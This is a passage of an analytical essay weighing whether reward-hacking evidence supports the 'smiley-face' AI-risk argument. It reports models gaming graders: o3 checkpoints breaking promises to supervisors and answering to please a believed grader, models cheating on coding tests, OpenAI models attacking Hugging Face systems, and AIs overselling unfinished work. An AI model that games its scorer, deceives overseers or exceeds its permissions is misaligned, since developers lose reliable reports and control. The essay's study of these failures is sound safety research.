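Zhong's toy experiment is unusual because anyone can read the transcripts from all 60 runs. The trained models were largely consistent from one question to another, but the model's ratings of its own answers had given it little guidance and did little to stop it from drifting. Before training, it gave a single number in only 71 of 248 attempts to rate its answers, and 42 of those numbers were 9, the highest possible.

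Zhong's scorer was not a reward model trained on preferences, so the experiment cannot show how often ordinary training produces word salad. No one seems to have counted this, though a developer could do so by repeating one ordinary training set-up many times and publishing every run, including those that collapse.

The evidence is strongest for the first two explanations. A policy that starts from human text and doesn't move far will usually write something people can read, however the reward model would score stranger text. This is less reassuring about future training, where policies may move much further from human text or find exploits in other ways.

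### Strange language in reasoning that no reward model scored

Some models have already written text that people struggle to read. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and developers train it largely on outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests. The reasoning of OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, included the phrase "they soared parted illusions overshadow marinade illusions". Words such as "vantage", "disclaim" and "watchers" kept appearing in odd places, as if they had meanings specific to o3.

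As far as OpenAI has disclosed, no reward model scored this text, so the odd words are not exploits of one. When OpenAI announced o1, an earlier reasoning model, in September 2024, it said it could not train user preferences into the reasoning because it might want to read the reasoning for signs of manipulation. The odd words suggest what can happen when nothing in training favors text that people like to read. The model began with human language, but a correct final answer earns the same reward however strange the reasoning before it was.

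The cause is disputed, though. Some observers suspect that OpenAI penalized suspicious reasoning and so taught o3 to obscure it, which would contradict the company's account. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who has seen o3's reasoning from various stages of its training, thinks the most likely cause was a stage in which the model learned by imitation to reason about safety rules. If he is right, training on outcomes was not the main cause.

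The strange idiom in o3's reasoning doesn't seem to be the start of a steady trend. Many later models have had somewhat odd reasoning, but o3's was the oddest. Strange wording can still carry information. In tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, o3 did about as well as o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Unlike gibberish that fools a reward model, which need not mean anything, reasoning has to help the model reach an answer, or at least not hinder it.

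### Models that try to please the grader

So far, the policies have mostly found exploits by trial and error. A policy that understood it was being scored could instead work out what earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training makes models do this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader (whatever scores its output) rewards.

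Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult software tests. It may do so out of habit, without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior. Its good behavior looks the same as that of a model that isn't seeking reward until the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want.

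To separate them, the researchers gave two copies of a model false beliefs by training them on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of Python code and users preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed this. The "grader gap" is how much more often the model uses a style when the documents say the grader, rather than users, prefers it. In a hypothetical case where the first copy uses its grader's style in 80% of its programs and the second uses that style in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. Reversing the preferences matters because documents that mention a style might make a model use it more often, regardless of who is said to prefer it.

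Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, on average across 14 coding tests. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set users against developers instead of involving a grader, so the later versions had evidently become more sensitive to graders in particular.

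One test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

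The change came from the documents about honesty. With the documents about finishing the task, the late version broke its promises 87% of the time, close to its usual rate. The model could keep its promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. A second honesty test, about falsifying reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

Sometimes the model stated its reasoning openly. When a user asked a late version for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example by hand, but the two versions they examined took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking.

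They expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning and models get better at recognizing their situation. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explain why variety in training might also matter. A trick that works in only one kind of task is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every kind. If training consists of a million attempts spread over 1,000 kinds of task, a trick specific to one of them has about 1,000 chances to be reinforced, but reward-seeking could have a million. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking overtake these narrower tricks even if it was very rare at the start.

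Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, gives a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Varied training is also a usual remedy for narrow exploits, since a trick that fails on most tasks earns little reward. Developers who use it for that purpose may therefore encourage reward-seeking.

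The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and found no measurable increase in reward-seeking after that training. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect.

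Reward-seeking would weaken the first explanation for readable exploits. A model that can predict what its grader will reward doesn't have to find high-scoring text by chance or improve it step by step. Marks and colleagues' model, for example, could exploit errors it had only just read about.

A reward-seeking model's exploits would probably still be readable in most cases. Its beliefs about graders come largely from human writing and its own training, and they concern things that can be described, such as even numbers, code blocks or broken promises. Few people could have told it that repeating "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages would get a high score from a particular reward model. A later model could now learn this from Zhang and colleagues' paper. If it also recognized the reward model scoring it, it could try the gibberish immediately, although a KL penalty would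 still discourage it from producing such text regularly.

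## Whether readable exploits count for or against the smiley-face picture

After the original argument over smiley faces, Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. A machine that shared all of them except the dislike of boredom, for example, might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated endlessly. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that realistic human faces are fragile in the same sense. A face without a nose doesn't look normal, yet machines that learn to draw faces don't leave out the nose.

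A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and a person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thought that a system trained on plenty of examples would make much smaller errors. Grace pointed to the website This Person Does Not Exist, which shows computer-generated faces. Although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo, almost none of them had anything obviously wrong.

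Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, was unimpressed: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Grace had looked at the faces a machine typically draws, whereas Soares was asking about the image, out of all possible images, that a machine would score as most like a face.

### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

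This Person Does Not Exist used two neural networks trained against each other. A generator draws faces, and a discriminator learns to tell the drawings from photographs. Visitors to the site see only the generator's work. In the online discussion of Soares's remark, one commenter pointed out that the generator's most typical face, drawn with all its random inputs set to zero, looks normal. Others replied that Soares meant the image the discriminator would score highest. They expected that image to look horrifying, though one admitted they hadn't tried it.

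Soares's defenders used essays to explain why the highest score matters. The most probable essay would be a single word, or one word repeated many times, which is useless to somebody who wants a brilliant essay. That person needs a measure of quality and the essay that scores highest on it. The measure has to stay accurate under a search that exploits its mistakes, which is much harder than judging typical essays well.

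Grace's defenders answered that good image generators don't maximize a score alone. Many combine a model of realistic images with a scorer that steers toward the requested subject. A machine could plan in a similar way, by combining a model of realistic futures with a scorer. If developers turned up the scorer's influence, the plans would score higher but become less realistic. The other side accepted that staying realistic works for faces, which are common in photographs. They doubted that it would work for the future, because the best futures may be very different from anything that has happened so far.

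Language model training has the same two ingredients. The starting model gives each text x a probability ρ(x), and the reward model gives it a score r(x). Under the formula for the KL penalty, the text that the best possible policy writes most often is the one that maximizes

r(x) + β log ρ(x)

When β is very large, the formula describes the starting model's most typical text, which corresponds to Grace's faces. When β is zero, only the score counts, and the formula describes Soares's maximally face-like image. Most of the readable exploits come from values of β in between, while Zhang and colleagues' gibberish comes from a search with β at zero.

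### Errors that are small everywhere, and errors that aren't

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agreed with Grace that a slightly wrong set of values can be harmless, but only if it is slightly wrong everywhere. Let U be the true value of an outcome and V the machine's learned estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let x be the best outcome according to U, and y the one the machine picks because it is best according to V. Then

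U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ U(x) − 2ε

The machine's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best possible outcome. Jenner and Treutlein were worried about values that are nearly right in familiar situations and completely wrong in a few others. In their main example, an AI tampers with its owners' sensors so that everything looks fine, and a reward learned from human approval scores the tampering highly.

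They also agreed with Soares about faces, writing that the "faciest image" according to a discriminator is not a face. They added that a generator only imitates faces that already exist. Nobody can use imitation to train an AI to do better than every human, because there are no examples of better-than-human work to imitate.

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues attacked are far more than slightly wrong on some text. On the Llama-based model, the better of the two searches found gibberish that scored 43.8 on average, while random tokens scored −3.4. The model may overrate one by ε and underrate the other by ε, so if the gibberish is really worth no more than random tokens, the gap of about 47 points can't exceed 2ε. That makes ε at least 23.6 points, and the guarantee allows a loss of about 47. GPT-5's answers beat random tokens by only about 21 points, so the guarantee is useless here.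 Yet this reward model ranked first on a standard test of ordinary comparisons. Grace's evidence about faces was also about ordinary cases, so it can't rule out enormous errors elsewhere, though whether those errors do any harm depends on whether something finds them.

### Familiar faults as evidence against the picture

A defender of Hibbard can point out that the exploits developers deal with in practice, such as padding, flattery and confident fabrication, are also ordinary human failings. If a reward model had learned one of the countless wrong rules that fit its labels, there would be no reason to expect this resemblance, because most of those rules would favor text that has nothing to do with what anybody likes.

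Grace's essay strengthens this argument. People's values differ, so "human values" covers a range rather than a single point, and an AI whose values fall within that range need not be worse than a powerful stranger. A machine that cares too much about being liked is flawed, but people know how to live with someone like that. Grace also had trouble describing a set of values that would be disastrous yet close enough to human ones for an AI to learn by mistake.

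The exploits came from policies that had learned to write from people, which weakens them as evidence. Such a policy would produce human-looking faults even if the reward model also gave gibberish high scores. The one-word search by Christian and colleagues avoids this problem because it tested every token without using a policy, and most of the reward models still ranked "love" highest. This is the best evidence for the defender's view, but it covers only one-token answers.

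### Nonsense as evidence for it

Yudkowsky's side can reply that researchers have now found the disputed text. Some of the best public reward models score gibberish far above a good story, and a search using only the scores was enough to find it. If ordinary training doesn't find such text, that's because it starts from human writing and doesn't move far from it, and both could change as developers train harder.

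Long texts also leave a great deal of room for errors, and a rough calculation shows how much. If the scores of N unrelated texts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the highest lies about

s√(2 ln N)

above the average. There are more than 10^10,000 strings of 2,048 tokens, which makes the square root about 215. So even if the scores of nonsense varied by only 1 point, the best nonsense would be some 215 points above the average.

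But the same formula also shows that nonsense doesn't have to score highest just because it outnumbers readable text. The best score's distance above the average grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the scores, but only with the square root of the logarithm of N. Suppose there are just 10^2,000 readable texts of that length, but their scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, because reward models learn to make fine distinctions among readable answers. The best of them would then score about 240 points above their average, which would itself be higher than the average for nonsense. These totals illustrate the point but aren't realistic, because real scores aren't independent draws from a normal distribution.

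### Both sides could have expected readable text

An observation that both sides of a dispute predict should hardly change anyone's mind. Yudkowsky predicted in 2003 that Hibbard's plan would seem to work until the machine became powerful, so the claim that limited training would produce readable text isn't an excuse invented after the fact.

The table gives an example. All the numbers in its first, second and fourth rows are invented. Someone starts out thinking three possibilities are equally likely, then sees an ordinary training run produce a readable exploit. They then learn that a search not restricted to human language found nonsense that the reward model scores above good answers.

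| | Optimum is nonsense and ordinary training reaches it | Optimum is nonsense but ordinary training doesn't reach it | Optimum is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that an ordinary run gives a readable exploit | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| Belief after seeing one | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Chance that a free search finds high-scoring nonsense | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Belief after seeing that too | 14% | 64% | 22% |

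The third row is each starting belief multiplied by the chance below it, with the results rescaled to add up to 100%. The readable exploit counts heavily against the first possibility but does little to distinguish between the other two. Anyone who expected chatbots to collapse into nonsense under ordinary training should have changed their mind by now, but padded answers are little evidence for or against the view that only a much stronger search would produce nonsense.

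Ten independent readable exploits would have a larger effect, lowering the odds of the second possibility against the third from 1:1 to about 0.58:1. But the real cases aren't independent, because almost all of the policies started from human text.

The 30% is the least certain number, because a reward model with a readable optimum could easily overrate some nonsense as well. If the chance of that were also 90%, the free search would not change any of the three beliefs. Zhang and colleagues' result is stronger evidence that reward models make huge mistakes than that their highest-scoring text is gibberish.

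Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view of ordinary behavior in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. On the page *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they write that an AI that truly wanted to help and one with strange drives that usually coincide with helping would behave alike most of the time. The difference should show up in unusual situations. They compare this with human evolution. For most of history, people's desires led them to have many children, and nobody could have told from this that they would use birth control once it existed.

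A theory that predicts good behavior now and disaster later is hard to test, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares. The criticism is fair when either side uses everyday chatbot behavior as evidence. It is less fair for reward models, because researchers can create the unusual situations on purpose. They have done so twice without a policy to keep the text human-like. One search produced "love" and the other produced gibberish.

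### A failure that looks ordinary

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes an AI catastrophe in which nothing has to look strange. Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, but they can't directly measure most of what they care about. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to lower the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. For a while, pursuing the measurable goal also serves the real one. As the systems get better, it stops doing so, and people gradually lose the ability to steer their society even though most of the numbers they look at are still improving.

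If this is how things go wrong, how the text looks hardly matters. The programs from Wen and colleagues' experiment, which passed their evaluators' tests but were still wrong, are a small-scale example of what Christiano describes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for MIRI, gives another example from older robotics work. A simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball, but it learned to hover in front of the ball so that a human observer thought it had succeeded.

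Pictures of faces are a misleading comparison in this respect, because a drawing only has to look like a face, and anyone can see whether it does. A plan, a proof or a medical answer can look right and still be wrong. Jenner and Treutlein therefore thought it would be unsafe to optimize an AI even against a perfect prediction of which answer people would choose.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly describes present-day systems as overselling their work, playing down problems, and claiming to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult, or not easily checked by a program. This behavior doesn't resemble a molecular smiley face, but it makes an AI harder to rely on for the work that is hardest to check.

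People can complain about ordinary-looking failures, which helps developers fix them. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and it reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to under 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. Christiano's story, however, depends on faults that users don't notice and so can't complain about.

This last reading is about how much harm readable exploits can do, so it doesn't really compete with the others. It could be right even if Hibbard was right that learned concepts stay recognizably human.

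### The three claims separately

The other readings partly conflict because they concern different parts of the smiley-face picture. Claim 1 was that a learned scorer gives its highest scores to things outside the intended category. Researchers have tested this strictly only for one-word answers, where most of the top-scoring words were sensible. For longer text, they have shown only that reward models score many things outside the category above things inside it. Examples range from jargon that people rejected but reward models scored highly to gibberish that outscored GPT-5. In the other direction, the reward model behind the flipped-sign accident gave its lowest scores to text that the people who trained it also considered the worst, at least among fluent texts.

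Whether claim 2 holds, that people wouldn't recognize the highest-scoring things as members of the category, depends mostly on how far the search could move from human writing. Searches that stayed close to it produced flattery, lists and text about weddings, all of which people recognize, while searches with no KL penalty produced "These These These" and multilingual code fragments. A few cases fall in between, such as the "pls halp" summaries and the ungrammatical sentences about authentic love that Christian and colleagues found for one small reward model. People would still recognize these as answers, though bad ones. So claim 2 is true of some text that scores very well, but nobody knows whether it is true of the highest-scoring text of any substantial length.

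Claim 3, that a strong optimizer will produce such things, has the least support. Bukharin and colleagues' overtrained policies seldom exposed a clear mistake by the reward model, and Zhang and colleagues had to scramble the vocabulary before their policy could find gibberish. But developers run today's optimizers for a limited time and stop them when something looks wrong. Yudkowsky's machine was much more capable than its makers, and they couldn't stop it. No experiment on reward models comes close to those conditions, so the failure to find nonsense in ordinary runs is only weak evidence against claim 3.

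### What is left of Hibbard's reply

Hibbard made two arguments in 2006, and the gibberish affects them differently. The first was that Yudkowsky had no right to assume a recognizer that misses distinctions obvious to any human. The gibberish counts against this argument because some of the best public reward models miss such distinctions.

He could reasonably answer that an 8-billion-parameter model is hardly the superintelligence he had in mind. But larger reward models have had absurd weaknesses too, such as the 340-billion-parameter one that overrated text without punctuation. Size alone doesn't seem to remove such mistakes, at least over the range researchers have tried.

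Hibbard's other argument was that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people about categories will come to agree with them. Reward models are trained in almost exactly this way, and they agree with people fairly well on ordinary text, but the agreement breaks down on text that raters were never shown. The evidence better supports recognition that keeps learning, which Hibbard wanted by then, because Bukharin and colleagues' search failed after retraining on exploits.

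Hibbard's method of continued learning works only if someone finds the bad cases while people can still label them, and if those people recognize them as bad. People easily recognize gibberish as bad, so gibberish exploits, which most resemble smiley faces, are good candidates for the method. It is less suited to persuasive wrong answers, which people often believe. If raters keep approving an invented statistic, for example, more of their labels will only reinforce the high score the reward model gives it.

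### A score for text isn't an agent's goal

The smiley-face story is about a machine that wants something and acts to get it, but all of this evidence concerns reward models, which score text and have no wants. A policy that has learned to write about weddings may simply have a habit that training reinforced, without wanting weddings or high scores.

Grace's essay develops this objection. A system can reliably push toward some result without looking for new and strange ways to bring it about. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", that tidies the house but doesn't try to take over the neighbors' houses to tidy more. Grace also doubts that the market would favor ruthless maximizers, because customers don't like products with destructive side effects.

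Jenner and Treutlein replied that the answer depends on how hard the task is. Driving a car may need only good reflexes. But if humanity has so far failed to do something, any system that reliably does it must, almost by definition, find a new way, and many new ways involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

The objection is right that a reward model's high score for gibberish doesn't mean that any machine would fill the world with gibberish. The evidence applies to agents only if an agent uses a learned scorer to choose between actions, or if training gives it goals that resemble the scorer's. Best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the answer, is a modest example of the first case. Højmark and colleagues' results on o3 suggest something closer to the second, because later versions of the model increasingly did whatever they believed the grader rewarded. But those versions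 were trying to please a grader they had read about, and the study doesn't show that they had adopted its preferences as their own.

Developers may also be able to avoid the problem by not building such a machine, as Joe Carlsmith argues against Yudkowsky and Soares in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. Carlsmith accepts that alien motivations would be a real problem in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as possible, as would even slightly flawed human motivations. But he argues that people don't need AIs of that kind, and that systems of intermediate ability could do much of the work of making later ones safe. On this view, the reward model's optimum matters little because developers wouldn't build an AI that reaches it. Text that exploits reward models isn't evidence about whether companies under pressure to compete will stop at that point.

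### Knowing what people want and not caring

*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey to a computer what they mean and prefer, which they couldn't do ten years ago, and that much of the older thinking about AI risk assumed they never would. Chatbots understand ordinary requests very well. A current model asked to make people happy would understand without being told that a molecular smiley face doesn't count.

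Yudkowsky had granted something like this by 2006, since his worry was about the machine's rule for scoring outcomes, not its knowledge. Today people usually summarize the worry by saying that an AI will know what people value and not care. People who followed the debate disagree about how new this idea is. In the 2022 discussion about faces, one commenter said that Yudkowsky's circle had once been unsure whether an AI would learn human values before it became dangerous. Another remembered hearing many times over the years that the AI would know and wouldn't care.

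In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of chatbots that encourage delusions. When asked in general terms, ChatGPT says that nobody should feed a vulnerable person's delusions, and it can explain how to avoid doing so. But in long conversations, it has told such people that they were brilliant. Allan Brooks escaped a delusion partly by asking a second chatbot, which quickly identified the first one's claims as baseless. *New York Times* reporters later found that the second chatbot could also encourage delusions.

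The supplement also considers a less worrying explanation, that a model deep in a strange conversation loses access to what it knows. Some results on cheating are harder to explain that way, because the instruction not to cheat was in the prompt. Rogero reprints figures from METR, a group that tests AI models, on a task where a model cheated in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended raised it to 95%.

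Reward models make this worry more precise. Claude 2's reward model, for example, could detect some flattery that it didn't usually penalize. The reward model that preferred gibberish to a story is built on a language model that could presumably tell them apart. In both cases the network probably contained the relevant information, but training on comparisons hadn't fully connected it to the score. So an AI can understand human values even when the signal used to train it is badly wrong about them in places. That doesn't tell us what a model trained on such a signal ends up caring about, if anything.

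### Weirdness and cheating

Yudkowsky and Soares write that chatbots behave badly "but, more to the point," weirdly, and that when they go wrong, they usually don't do so the way a human would. They expect companies to suppress each visible fault in turn without removing the cause. They think training gives an AI brittle stand-ins for the intended goal, and that these will diverge from it as the AI becomes more capable.

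Flattery is a poor example of weirdness because human raters reward it and people often flatter one another. OpenAI partly attributed the GPT-4o episode to its users' own approval. Someone who constantly flattered a friend who was losing touch with reality would be a terrible friend, but we could still understand the behavior. A better example from the supplement is GPT-5's fiction, which is full of tortured metaphors. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at the University of Munich, found that other language models misidentified this fiction as human writing. It is readable, but people who know good prose dislike it. It would fully count as an exploit if GPT-5 had learned the style from language model judges, but the supplement doesn't establish that.

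Rogero's report from September 2026 hardly relies on weirdness. It defines reward hacking as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores well, and describes a progression from accidental tricks to deliberate cheating. ChatGPT's goblins are one of the earlier steps. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was trying to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one coding test. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to get better results on tests they had been given.

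These cases provide little evidence about claim 1, since most of the scorers were automated tests rather than concepts learned from people's choices. They matter more for claim 3, because the models found their exploits by reasoning and planning rather than by chance. The exploits became more harmful but no harder to understand, since stealing the answers to an exam, for example, is a familiar human way to cheat.

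Even so, Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Two of the studies in Rogero's report found that they generally do, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. A third found that more capable models cheat less. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, whose author is comparatively optimistic about alignment, says that persistent cheating ought to surprise optimists but doesn't look like scheming for power.
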